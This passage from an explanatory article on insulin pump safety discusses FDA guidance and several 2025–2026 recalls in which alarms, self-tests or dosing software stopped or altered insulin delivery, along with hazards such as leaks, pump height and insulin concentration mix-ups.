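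The 2014 guidance recommends that the pump have a safety case, a structured argument linking each safety claim to evidence. Each hazardous situation should have at least one control, and the manufacturer should test every control in the finished design. The hazard analysis should include common-cause failures. The guidance is not binding. Pumps that accept commands from a separate controller also have their own regulation.

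These requirements leave much of the choice between hardware and software to the manufacturer. In February 2026, for example, the FDA cleared a software-only device from Medtronic, an algorithm that acts on predicted low glucose. When the agency authorised the first stand-alone controller in 2019, it warned that wrong calculations and commands could still occur, as Health Data Management reported.

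### Recalls: barriers that act wrongly and hazards they miss

In November 2026, the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps because their blockage alarms could go off when nothing was blocked. Each false alarm suspends insulin delivery until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. By 28 October, the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The count doesn't show how often this happens per pump, but it shows that a safety barrier can hurt many people by stopping a machine they depend on.

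A gentler response might be to sound the alarm and continue the background dose for another hour. If the blockage were real, at most 0.8 more units would build up behind it in the imaginary adult's pump. If the alarm were false, the adult would miss no insulin during that hour. Someone would still have to respond before the hour ended.

Self-tests can cause the same kind of harm. The Mobi has a motor that vibrates for alerts, and the FDA describes a software fault that could make the pump wrongly report this motor as broken. The pump then stopped delivering insulin, and MedTech Dive reported four serious injuries. The vibration motor plays no part in pumping insulin, so a warning and a louder sound would have been more proportionate than stopping delivery.

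Other recalls involved hazards that the barriers missed. In some Omnipod pumps, a small tear let insulin leak before it reached the body. Epocrates' *Omnipod Pod recall* (2026) warns that this could happen without an alarm. A pressure sensor is poorly suited to detecting a leak because a leak does not make pressure build up.

Gravity can change the dose delivered by Medtronic's MiniMed pumps, which the company began recalling in February 2026. According to the FDA, the pumps can deliver too much insulin when they are above the infusion site and too little when they are below it. Raising a pump by half a metre adds about 5 kilopascals of pressure, whatever the software commands. FDA guidance had listed this hazard more than eleven years earlier.

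Dosing software has also made errors that a maximum might not catch. A correction dose can be within every limit and still be dangerous for someone who doesn't need it. An October 2025 recall covered 122,958 Tandem pumps, by PlainRecalls' count, because a defect could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose.

Finally, a pump measures how far its plunger moves, not the insulin's concentration. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* warns that confusing standard insulin with a double-strength version could double the dose. The insulin allowed by every limit in the example would double too, so the cautious allowance of 1 extra unit overnight would become 2, and the background dose would add another 6.4 units. A double-strength cartridge that does not fit a standard pump would help prevent this with a simple mechanical interlock.
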